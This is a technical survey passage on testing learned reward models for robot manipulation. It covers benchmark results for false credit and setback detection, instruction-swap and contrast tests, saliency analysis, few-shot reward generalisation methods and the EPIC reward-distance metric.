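The suites for missing effects and broken constraints are a harder test, because the robot looks competent even when it fails. Liang and colleagues said a failure received false credit if its final score reached the median for completed rollouts of the same task. The rate was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer and 56% for TOPReward. These suites have only 34 failed rollouts, so 3% is a single video, but the gap between the best and worst models is still far too large to be chance.

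### Moment-by-moment credit is much weaker

A robot that learns from a score at every step needs that score to fall when something goes wrong. The survey checked this at one-second intervals. The record of the task changed in 17,381 intervals and fell in 1,702 of them, about 10%.

For falls, precision is the share of a model's predicted falls that really were falls, and recall is the share of real falls that it predicted. The F1 score combines them:

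F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-6.1 Sol, given each whole video in order, had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.24. Its F1 of 0.37 was the best of any evaluator with a single camera. Most of the falls it reported were real, but it missed about three-quarters of all falls. When it compared two neighbouring images at a time instead, recall rose to 0.36 and precision dropped to 0.33. The results therefore depend partly on how the tester poses the question.

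Macro-F1 averages the F1 for falls and the F1 for rises. A rule that always predicts a rise, without using the video, gets an F1 of 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. Half of the 18 specialised models tested with one camera scored lower than this rule.

The next table gives the F1 for falls in each suite. The VLMs were given whole videos. VLAC-Cut is a reward model trained on recordings that include failures and recoveries.

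| Model | False credit | Motion without its effect | Broken constraint | Lost condition | Missing view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 0.352 | 0.114 | 0.438 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 0.243 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.317 | 0.208 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.335 | 0.205 |
| Robometer | 9% | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.262 | 0.205 |
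| RoboReward 4B | – | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.082 | 0.052 |

VLAC-Cut had the best F1 for detecting setbacks among specialised single-camera models, but it gave false credit to half of the failures that looked competent. RoboReward is an excellent filter but barely responds to setbacks, because most are too small to change the grade on its five-point scale.

These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. About half of the falls occur when an attempt fails and the labelling program removes the temporary credit it gave while the attempt was under way. A reward model that gives no credit until the attempt succeeds has none to remove, but the test still counts this as a miss. Each suite also includes ordinary drops and failed attempts as well as its special cases, so it helps to look at particular kinds of event.

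Evaluators seem to give a robot some credit for completing an action, even when the action doesn't advance the task. In one rollout, a robot went through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and six of the nine evaluators that the survey plotted kept or raised their scores afterwards. A broader check used 922 intervals in which the robot completed an action but got no closer to fulfilling the task. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 compared neighbouring images, they predicted progress in these intervals 9 to 10 percentage points more often than in intervals where neither the completed actions nor the task progress changed.

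Broken constraints were the hardest suite, with 19 of 26 evaluators doing worse than always predicting a rise. When a robot released a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5 went on to report full progress. VLMs that saw whole videos caught at most 6% of the benchmark's 54 falls that follow a wrong placement, compared with 12% to 39% of the falls after a drop or a failed release. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check it against the instruction.

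Results were better for **lost conditions**, where the robot undid something it had achieved. Robometer predicted a fall in 55% of these intervals, compared with about 15% of all intervals. A newer version of Dopamine predicted a fall in 68% of the lost-condition intervals, VLAC-Cut in 15% and RoboReward in none. But all 66 lost-condition intervals come from seven rollouts, so one unusual video could change the percentages a lot.

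The survey concludes that moment-by-moment credit follows the course of a rollout more closely than the state of the task. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated better with elapsed time than with the task record in most of the 131 rollouts that had a setback or ended incomplete. The effect was small, with a median difference between the two correlations of at most 0.05 for every evaluator. The wrong placements that evaluators missed are stronger evidence, because in those cases the robot appeared to make progress but clearly did not follow the instruction.

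### When the camera misses the decisive moment

The benchmark pairs 347 poor-view videos with a good view of the same execution. The poor view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators, by up to 0.13. In one successful rollout, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the drawer front and never showed the opener going in.

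A score of 0.04 could mean that the robot failed or that it succeeded out of the camera's view, and none of the 27 evaluators has an output that distinguishes the two. When comparing neighbouring images from 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of intervals. This is partly because the prompt allowed only two answers, closer to the goal or further from it. When the same VLMs could give each image any score from 0 to 100, they kept their scores almost constant, which is sensible when none of the task is visible. The direction test counted this as an error because the task was advancing out of view. So the study shows that current reward models don't report missing evidence, but it doesn't show that the underlying VLMs can't recognise when evidence is missing.

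More cameras help models that have separate inputs for them. Four versions of Dopamine scored 0.07 to 0.10 higher in Macro-F1 with three cameras than with one, and they did better with three cameras and a poor main view than with one good view. Part of that gain may come from fixing an awkward one-camera set-up, in which the testers fed the same image to all three inputs.

### Changing only the instruction

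An instruction-swap test scores the same video with different instructions, so any change in the score must come from the instruction. The test needs no new recordings.

Liang and colleagues, the separate team that built Robometer, ran a large version of this test. They scored each successful video of an unseen task under every task's instruction and arranged the scores in a grid, with the matching pairs on the diagonal. Robometer's high scores were more concentrated there than those of any other model they tested, which suggests that its scores follow the instruction well.

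Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *CRITICHACK* by swapping instructions that differ in one word. In their simulated task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When it acts on the wrong object, it usually pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open. They rescored 3,584 recorded rollouts with Robometer.

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
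|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Every score drops sharply when the instruction asks for a cup, so Robometer does use the instruction. But when the instruction asks for the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still score higher than videos of the top drawer opening. The middle-drawer videos even score higher when the instruction names a different drawer than when it names the middle one. Some of those rollouts also opened the upper drawer, which may explain part of their 0.747 score under the top-drawer instruction, but it would not explain their still higher score under the bottom-drawer instruction. RoboReward 8B has the same problem. For the instruction "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to videos of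 the middle drawer opening and 4.83 to videos of the top one.

Both results can be right because they involve different alternatives. The tasks in Robometer's grid mostly differ in the action, the objects or the scene, so a model can do well just by recognising the kind of task. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to any video of the right kind of task and 0.01 to everything else. In a grid of ten different kinds of task, the matching pair gets 0.7 / (0.7 + 9 × 0.01), or 89%, of the total score in its column. If three of the ten tasks are opening different drawers of one cabinet, the matching pair's share in each of those three columns drops to 0.7 / (3 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.01), or 32%. The average over all ten columns is still 72%, which would hide the weakness.

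Robometer's training makes this outcome likely. Including wrong-task pairs, half of them from a single dataset, raised the rank correlation on new recordings from 0.56 to 0.64. But two recordings of different tasks rarely show the same action on neighbouring objects, so training seldom requires the model to distinguish which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on neighbouring objects. The weakness also affected the policies they trained on Robometer's score, which opened the wrong drawer more often.

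Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under "open the middle drawer" is a simpler way to try to cancel the credit for opening any drawer, but it ranks the wrong rollouts above the correct ones. With the averages above, the difference is −0.068 for the correct rollouts and +0.017 for the wrong ones.

RRM-Bench-1K contains a milder swap. In 322 cases, the robot had finished a narrower instruction, such as one covering a single object, but not the full task, so the narrower instruction should earn a higher score at that moment. VLMs that saw whole videos scored it higher in 68% to 90% of cases, but the four versions of Dopamine did so in only 29% to 38%.

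Testers can also reword an instruction without changing its meaning, and the score should stay the same. Robometer doesn't always pass this check. In one video of a robot making coffee, its progress score stalled under a brief instruction but rose steadily under a more detailed one. Liang and colleagues present this as evidence that the model follows the instruction. It also means that two users who want the same coffee can get different rewards if they word the request differently.

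### Looking inside the reward model

Contrast tests compare a reward model's scores without examining how it computes them. Attribution methods, such as the saliency maps that Tien and colleagues used, are meant to show which parts of an input produced a score. For an image, a saliency map colours each pixel by how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied these methods to learned rewards, to their knowledge the first use of neural network interpretability tools for this purpose. In one test, an agent in a small grid world earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. The reward network received images from before and after each move. The intended rule requires both images because the agent hides the goal when it covers it. But the saliency map showed that the network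 responded almost entirely to the image from after the move.

The team guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving a score of 1 if no goal was visible and 0 otherwise. They built images to test this. Removing the goal gave a score near 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals on the grid, reaching one of them gave a score near 0. With many goals the score became strongly negative, which the team had not predicted. The map had shown the team where to look, but they needed the altered images to find that the network was subtracting reward for visible goals.

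A map for the video game Seaquest showed, also unexpectedly, that the reward network responded most to the score display at the edge of the screen. In Breakout, which also has a score display, the network responded to the ball. The responses differed because Seaquest updates its display in the same frame as the reward, while Breakout updates it one frame later, too late to help predict the reward. After the researchers removed the displays, the network's rewards stayed accurate in Breakout but became noisy in Seaquest.

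Confirming that a reward model uses a shortcut doesn't show how a policy trained on it will behave. In the grid world with two goals, the network's scores were badly wrong, but policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Covering one goal left one visible instead of two, and this still earned a higher score than anything else the agent could do. Michaud and colleagues point out that saliency methods treat every change in the score as equally important. But rescaling all the rewards is harmless, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may ruin the policy even if few scores change. They also imagined a world where the shortcut would fail completely because an object there deletes all the goals. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object.

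A map of the drawer videos might well highlight the gripper and the moving drawer, where a person would also look, without showing whether the word "middle" affects the score.

Later studies have paired attribution with changes to the input. Tien and colleagues combined their maps with tests that removed irrelevant measurements. Researchers can now also edit robot videos precisely in simulation. Luo and colleagues took rollouts of the drawer task, returned the drawers that the instruction didn't name to their starting positions, and rendered the images again. Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer rollouts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes only fell from 0.64 to 0.61. So most of the score for wrong-drawer rollouts came from the movement of drawers that the instruction didn't name.

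### A contrast set for "wipe the stain"

Such a test for a household robot might use a table with two stains, one next to a cup of coffee and one next to a plate, and the instruction "wipe the stain next to the cup". Except for the blocked view, every video has the same camera, starting scene and rag.

| Rollout | What happens | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wipe | Ten seconds of wiping remove the stain by the cup | Highest |
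| Quick wipe | Three seconds of wiping remove the same stain | Equal to the slow wipe |
| Half wipe | Ten seconds of wiping remove half of it | In between |
| Hovering rag | The rag makes the same ten-second sweep just above the table | Lowest |
| Wrong stain | Ten seconds of wiping remove the stain by the plate | Lowest |
| New spill | The stain is gone after six seconds, then the robot tips the cup over the same spot | Lowest, after a peak at six seconds |
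| Blocked view | The slow wipe, filmed from behind the arm | No score, or "cannot tell" |

The expected order is

slow wipe = quick wipe > half wipe > hovering rag = wrong stain = new spill

Someone who minds fresh coffee more than an old stain could put the new spill last on its own.

The pattern of mistakes indicates which cue the score follows. A model that rewards elapsed time or arm movement scores the hovering rag as high as the slow wipe, and the quick wipe lower. A model that rewards the removal of any stain scores the hovering rag correctly but gives full marks for removing the wrong stain. A model that never lowers its score is wrong only on the new spill.

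Two of the videos can then be used to test an instruction swap. If the instruction becomes "wipe the stain next to the plate", the wrong-stain video is now the success and the slow wipe is the failure, so the wrong-stain video should score higher. If the slow wipe still scores higher, the model has the drawer problem.

A model that scored at random would rank the slow wipe above all three complete failures a quarter of the time. Repeating the set in five kitchens reduces the chance of passing every time by luck to (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

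## How far does a reward learned from few examples generalise?

A reward learned from a few examples works in a new situation only if whatever made the examples score well still matters there. Three or five examples are rarely enough to determine what that was, so how the reward generalises also depends on the features the reward model receives, its earlier training, and any information people have given it about the task.

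Suppose a person shows a robot three times how to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk and over an open laptop, keeping the cup upright each time. At least four rules fit all three demonstrations. The table lists what each rule requires in two new scenes where the robot could save time by tilting the cup.

| Rule | Empty cup over the laptop | Full cup over a metal sink |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cups upright | Upright | Upright |
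| Keep anything holding liquid upright | May tilt | Upright |
| Keep everything upright above laptops | Upright | May tilt |
| Keep liquids upright above things that water can damage | May tilt | May tilt |

The two scenes together are enough to tell all four rules apart, since no two rows are the same. Fifty more demonstrations with the same coffee and laptop would not help distinguish any of the rules.

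A reward model that receives only the cup's tilt can learn only the first rule. If it also receives the laptop's position, it can learn the third. It can learn the second or fourth only if its inputs indicate what is in the cup. Extra inputs also let the model learn more wrong rules, as the distractor features did in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Earlier training makes some rules easier to learn than others, and a sentence such as "coffee would ruin the computer" directly indicates the fourth rule.

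### Starting from related tasks

Before 2022, a neural network usually needed thousands of answered comparisons to learn a robot reward. PEBBLE, a leading method, needed 25,000 to learn to open a drawer in simulation. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) reduced the number about twentyfold by first training the reward model on other tasks.

They used meta-learning, which trains a network so that it adapts quickly. Let ψ be the network's weights and L(ψ, Dᵢ) its error on the comparisons from earlier task i. Ordinary pretraining would minimise the sum of these errors. Meta-learning instead minimises the errors that remain after one small learning step on each task:

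minimise Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here α is the size of the step and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. The resulting weights may fit no single task well, but they are one short step from a good fit to each.

On a new task, the method's questions cover the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. After each batch of answers, the model returns to its pretrained weights and adapts to all the answers collected so far. Policies did worse when the model kept training from its latest weights instead.

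The main experiment used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. After pretraining on 10 tasks, the method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new ones. However, a twentieth of 25,000 comparisons is still 1,250. The answers in this experiment also came from the simulator's reward function. Hejna and Sadigh separately trained policies from people's answers and tried the method on a physical arm.

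The saving in examples depends on how much the new task has in common with the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect data on opening windows and drawers to help with opening doors, because the rewards share parts. Their method also assumes that every task has the same state measurements and possible actions, so it can't be used across robots with different joints.

Training on related tasks doesn't always help a reward model generalise to a new one. Hwang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on 6,000 comparisons from three Meta-World tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall. They then tested it on lifting the puck with no wall. Without any comparisons from the new task, it picked the better of two attempts 55% of the time, barely more than guessing. It had reached only 58% on lifting the puck over the wall, so it had learned little about lifting that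 could transfer.

Pretraining on far more data has limits too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained Meta-World policies on grades from RoboReward, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of videos. They tried three ways of scaling the grades, and none led to consistent success. One explanation they suggest is that a model trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones.

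### Leaving appearance out of the reward

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, a system that learns a reward from five demonstrations. Its reward model never receives colour, so it can't mistake a change in a cup's colour for a change of task. A person marks the relevant objects once for each type of task, which takes about a minute. Software then finds those objects in every new video, tracks points on them in three dimensions, and expresses the points' positions relative to the objects instead of the camera.

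GPT-4.1 writes short programs that turn these tracks into a progress score, and a numerical search sets the thresholds and weights. The search uses three demonstrations, and the other two are kept to check that the program also works on demonstrations the search didn't use. A program does well if its score rises through each demonstration and it identifies the right stage of the task. FLORA turns the progress score into a reward through potential-based shaping, and adds milestone bonuses that the robot keeps even if it later drops the object.

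Xu and colleagues tested the reward on eight Meta-World tasks, changing the position, the viewpoint and the object separately. For each task, they used the reward to score ten successful, ten partly successful and ten random attempts, then compared the ranking with the simulator's. The baseline was a version of ReWiND trained on the same five demonstrations and its usual large dataset.

| Change from the demonstrations | Correlation with time in successes: FLORA | ReWiND | Ranking of attempts: FLORA | ReWiND |
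|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Object and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera turned 30° | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Object's colour and size changed | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA ranked attempts better than ReWiND in every comparison, but the paper overstates how well its rewards generalise by calling them invariant. FLORA's ranking score dropped with each change, and its lead over ReWiND shrank from 0.27 to 0.08 with new objects.

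The results on a real robot arm were stronger. The team learned a reward for opening a box, then reused it unchanged to train new policies for 30 minutes each. With the box moved 5 cm in each of two directions, the policy succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 10 for a policy trained on ReWiND's reward. The counts were 19 and 0 with the box moved 10 cm, and 15 and 2 with the camera turned by almost 45°. With two new boxes, the policies succeeded 18 and 17 times, while those trained on ReWiND's reward never succeeded. A simple success classifier led to no successes in any of these tests, but it had also led to none after an hour with the original box, so its failures here are not evidence about how well it generalises.

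The five demonstrations have to be varied. For a lever-pulling task, Xu and colleagues compared demonstrations that covered the full range of positions, half of it and an eighth of it. On the usual test, which used familiar positions, the ranking scores were similar (0.88, 0.92 and 0.89). After the 40 cm shift, they were 0.92, 0.71 and 0.17, so testing only familiar positions would have missed how poorly the reward generalised from the narrower demonstrations.

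Xu and colleagues also replaced the written program with a neural network that received the same tracks. The network fitted successes slightly more closely, with correlation with time rising from 0.97 to 0.99, but it was worse at recognising failures, and the ranking score fell from 0.80 to 0.60. After the position shift, the ranking scores were closer, at 0.57 for the program and 0.52 for the network. Removing the object-centred coordinates reduced the score more, to 0.47. This suggests that the program mostly helps with recognising failures and the coordinates with handling new positions.

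Discarding appearance also discards information that some tasks need. Tracked points show how far a cup tilts and how close it is to a laptop, but not whether it is full, so FLORA couldn't distinguish the first two rules in the coffee example. FLORA also assumes that progress never has to be reversed. If a peg jams in a hole, the robot must pull it partly out and try again, but the shaping penalises pulling it out. Xu and colleagues write that their design eliminates reward hacking, but the mathematical guarantee covers only the shaping. If the separate success signal is triggered by opening the wrong box, the best policy under the combined reward still opens the wrong box.

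### Using language to choose between rules

In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person always keeps a cup of coffee away from a laptop. A robot may learn from this to avoid laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. The paper's method uses a language model to infer the broader purpose.

GPT-4o receives the person's demonstrations and a default controller's movements in the same scenes, both written as measurements such as the distance between two named objects. It then proposes a purpose that explains how the demonstrations differ from the default movements. In a new scene, it matches each object to a training object with the same role or marks it as irrelevant. The robot then applies the learned reward as if each matched object were the training object. In the coffee example, a tablet would count as a laptop and a metal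 sink would be irrelevant.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. Within each task, no object appeared in both training and testing. GIFT picked the person's preferred movement more often than methods that matched objects by appearance, by name, or with GPT-4o but no inferred purpose. It beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks, and by 20% on packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. Some objects were decoys. For example, if the demonstrations show a paintbrush going into a bag of art supplies, modelling clay belongs there too, but a toothbrush, which has a similar name, and a broomstick, which has a similar shape, do not.

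GIFT also favoured the right objects on a physical arm, but it only ranked a few candidate movements there, which is easier than training a policy.

The demonstrations don't determine how broad the inferred purpose should be. That depends heavily on the prompt, which instructs GPT-4o to name categories rather than particular objects. This suited the tests, where every intended purpose was a category, such as storing valuables. But if someone worried about only one of two laptops because the other was waterproof, the inferred rule would be too broad. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the breadth of the inferred purpose can vary unpredictably, and that GIFT can't yet abstain when the inference is uncertain. They prove that matching two situations changes the score little if the situations are similar enough. But the version they tested treats every match as perfectly similar, even when the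 match is wrong, so the bound can't be used to detect a bad match.

People can also state the purpose themselves, as in the method of Hwang and colleagues, where they give reasons for their comparisons. In the task of picking the larger cube, with numerical inputs, a standard reward model was right 54% of the time after the colours were swapped. Accuracy was 82% when every comparison had a reason and 78% when only a quarter did. Using 16 different wordings of the reason raised accuracy from 82% to 87%.

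Adding reasons helped more than collecting ten times as many comparisons. With 200 comparisons per task, a standard two-task model scored 57% and the model with reasons scored 73%. With 2,000, they scored 69% and 91%. Reasons also helped when the background changed. In one set of simulated pushing videos, the better attempts had a blue background and the worse ones a grey one. After the team swapped the backgrounds, the standard model was right 23% of the time and the best model with reasons 79%.

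Transfer to a new task was weaker. For lifting the puck without a wall, reasons raised accuracy from 55% to 66%. In one test with four cube tasks, they lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to compare each pair of rollouts on several named qualities, such as speed, hygiene or damage to the toast, instead of giving a reason for one overall judgement. A rollout in which the robot carries a cup might win on "keeps the cup level" and lose on "stays clear of the laptop". They train a single VLM-based reward model to score any named quality, applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each one separately. The policy then learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's scores, and the user asks for high scores on the qualities they want.

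On four real tasks, with 20 attempts per task, this policy succeeded 75% of the time on average. Imitation learning with added successful rollouts succeeded 37% of the time. Learning from one overall preference per pair succeeded 34% of the time, even though it used about as many labels on most tasks. Each label also took less time to collect, because people could give several after watching two videos once.

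The evidence on generalisation comes mainly from a simulated task with two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When asked for both speed and the right peg, the robot finished in 253 steps on average, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on overall preferences. Speed learned on the left peg had carried over to the right. The simulation had a separate output for each quality and no language input, so the transfer came from keeping the qualities separate.

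Annotators could name their own qualities in only one of the four real tasks, plating toast, where they used 41 different labels. The team fixed the qualities in advance for the other three. The policy also accepts only the qualities chosen for its training, so a user who later starts to care about noise would need a new policy.

### When the predicted reward rose and the nut never reached the peg

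A plain instruction can be too vague for a vision-language model that judges success. In Meta-World's Assemble-Nut task, a robot has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Gumbsch and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL this instruction, had it answer 1 for success or 0 for failure at every step, and trained a policy on the answers. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never solved the task in any of five runs.

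The VLM's reward was poor on three successful demonstrations. The team cut each demonstration into clips of increasing length and labelled each clip by whether the task was complete at its end. The VLM classified 5.3% of the unfinished clips as successful, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. Some of the false successes occurred as early as when the robot picked up the nut.

The team designed this run to make the problem obvious. It queries a VLM at every step, which is too slow for most real training. Their other experiments query the VLM once, at the end of each attempt.

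Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before the policy starts training. A second VLM receives the current instruction, a demonstration and examples of wrong answers, and proposes a new wording. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it raises

score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips correctly marked 0 and TPR is the share of finished clips correctly marked 1. The tiny weight on TPR makes avoiding false successes the priority.

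When the task was to place a can in a container, the original instruction had a true negative rate of 73.9% and a true positive rate of 100%, for a score of 0.749. The best new wording had a true negative rate of 100% and a true positive rate of 68.8%, for a score of 1.007. But a useless instruction that always produces the answer 0 would score almost as high, at 1.000. The search for wordings can get stuck on such instructions, so the team ran it ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

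For Assemble-Nut, the new wording eliminated false successes on the demonstrations and raised the share of recognised successes from 0.6% to 14.9%. Across the Meta-World tasks, tuned instructions increased policy success by up to 40%. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the tuned instruction than with the original, and similar to the rate from training on a hand-made success check.

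The tuned instructions are in plain English, so anyone can see which cues they depend on. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. Two for closing a box require the box to be off the table, which has nothing to do with whether it is closed. Another describes a blue stick as red. These instructions still worked in the scenes they came from, and policies trained with different wordings for the same task reached similar success rates. In a kitchen without a green dot, the coffee-machine instruction would reject every success. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that their method could overfit in this way if the visual conditions change, and suggest using demonstrations from several cameras.

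### Changing one factor at a time

These studies all test some form of generalisation, but they change different things.

| Study | What changed after learning | What stayed the same or went untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | The task, with new comparisons to adapt to it | The state measurements and possible actions |
| Xu and colleagues | Position, viewpoint, object | Robot, user |
| Amin and colleagues | Objects and their layout, together | Viewpoint, robot, accuracy of object names |
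| Hwang and colleagues | Object colour, background colour, task | Viewpoint, robot, real people's reasons |
| Torne and colleagues | The combination of qualities the user asks for | Object type, viewpoint, robot |
| Gumbsch and colleagues | The policy's learning algorithm | Object, scene, viewpoint, robot, user |

None of the 2026 studies reuses a learned reward on a different kind of robot, or checks whether a reward learned from one person suits another person. When a test changes several things at once, it is unclear which change caused a lower score. Even Xu and colleagues, who separate the factors most carefully, change an object's colour and size together.

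A test of the coffee reward could start with four recorded movements on the original desk. From best to worst, the robot carries a full cup upright, tilts it without spilling, spills coffee on the desk, and spills it on the laptop. If the reward model can't rank these correctly, there is no point in testing it elsewhere. If it can, the tester changes one factor, repeats the movements, and writes down the intended order before looking at the scores.

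| Factor | Change | Intended order |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Laptop moved 5 cm, then 10 cm, then 40 cm | Same |
| Viewpoint | Camera turned 15°, then 30°, then 45° | Same |
| Appearance | Red cup instead of white | Same |
| Similar object | Tablet instead of laptop | Same |
| Different object | Metal sink instead of laptop | Spilling into the sink now beats spilling on the desk |
| Contents | Empty cup | Upright and tilted now tie |
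| Robot | A different arm makes the same movements | Same |
| User | Someone who doesn't mind a wet desk | Spilling on the desk now ties with tilting |

The test needs changes that should alter the order as well as changes that shouldn't. A model that ignored the object under the cup would pass the tablet test but fail the sink test. Changing a factor in steps helps find where the reward stops working. In the box-opening experiment, ReWiND's reward led to 10 successes out of 20 after the smaller shift and none after the larger one, so testing only one distance would have missed the drop.

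Each factor should have its own result, such as the Kendall correlation between the model's order and the intended one. A reward model that scores 1.0 on four factors and 0 on viewpoint has the same average as one that scores 0.8 on all five. The first would suit a robot with a fixed camera but be useless on one whose camera moves. The results should also include a description of the demonstrations. After the position shift, the lever-pulling reward failed when the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of positions, and its ranking score also fell to 0.13 when all five demonstrations contained random errors.

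Random scores would order four movements correctly once in 24 tries on average, so the test needs several desks and cups. Finally, the tester should combine some of the changes that the model handled correctly on their own. A taller cup and a lower camera might each cause no trouble, but together they could hide the laptop.

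## Can a learned reward be compared with the intended one without training a robot?

In simulation, if the intended reward is a known function, a program can measure how far a learned reward is from it without training a policy on either. Nobody has that function for a real robot, so the learned reward has to be compared with people's judgements instead, and the comparison covers only the behaviour they judged.

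Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and seeing what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test is slow and can fail a good reward because the learning algorithm did badly, or pass a bad one because its errors didn't matter in the test. Suppose someone wants nuts on a plate, would accept a bowl, and minds if they land on the counter. A robot trained on a reward that ranks the plate first, the counter second and the bowl last will behave correctly as long as there is a plate. Without one, it will pour the nuts onto the counter even if a bowl is available.

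### Why subtracting the two rewards misleads

Subtracting one reward from the other at every step and averaging the differences reveals little about behaviour, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. If the intended reward is 1 when the nuts reach the plate, a learned reward of 100 for the same event is off by 99 but favours the same policies. If the intended reward is 0.001, a learned reward of −0.001 is off by only 0.002 but favours keeping the nuts off the plate.

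Potential-based shaping causes the same problem because it can change the reward at every step without changing which policy is best. A useful distance between rewards must therefore stay the same when either reward is rescaled or shaped this way.

### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) starts by removing the shaping. For each state s, it calculates m(s), the average reward for moving from s to a state drawn at random. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers this average by Φ(s), apart from a constant that is the same for every state. The averages therefore contain the information needed to cancel the potential. If M is the average of m(s) over all states, the canonical form of the reward for moving from s to s′ is

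C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

The full version also averages over actions. In an invented example with γ = 1, a cup is either far from the plate or near it, and the robot earns 1 for bringing it near. The shaped reward uses a potential of 0 for far and 2 for near.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Near to far | 0 | −2 | 0.25 |
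| Stay far | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Stay near | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

For the move from far to near, the original reward gives 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the shaped reward gives 3 − 1 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Moving the cup back also has a canonical value of 0.25, because the robot has to move it back before it can earn the reward again.

EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't affect ρ. The correlation runs over a coverage distribution, which is a chosen collection of moves, such as those of a robot that acts at random. The distance is

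D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards have a correlation (ρ) of 1 and a distance of 0. A correlation of 0.8 gives a distance of √0.1, or about 0.32. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and exactly opposite rewards are 1 apart.

Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards for a nine-cell grid with a cliff. If every move works as intended, both rewards have the same best policy, so training a policy on each would suggest that they are equivalent. But their EPIC distance is 0.27, and on a slippery grid only one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile.

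### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if a policy is the best one under the learned reward, then

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the intended reward over the coverage distribution. K measures coverage, like C in the earlier bound. Neither reward's best policy may make any move, at any time step, more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The bound holds in any environment that meets this condition, including one where nobody has tested the robot.

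But the bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200. With K = 10, the bound falls below 200 only if the distance is under 0.0125, which requires a correlation of about 0.9997. The evidence for using EPIC on less accurate rewards therefore comes from experiments.

In the main experiment, a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2.

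| Learned reward | Distance over random moves | Over expert moves | Over a mixture | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Fitted to demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the test | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

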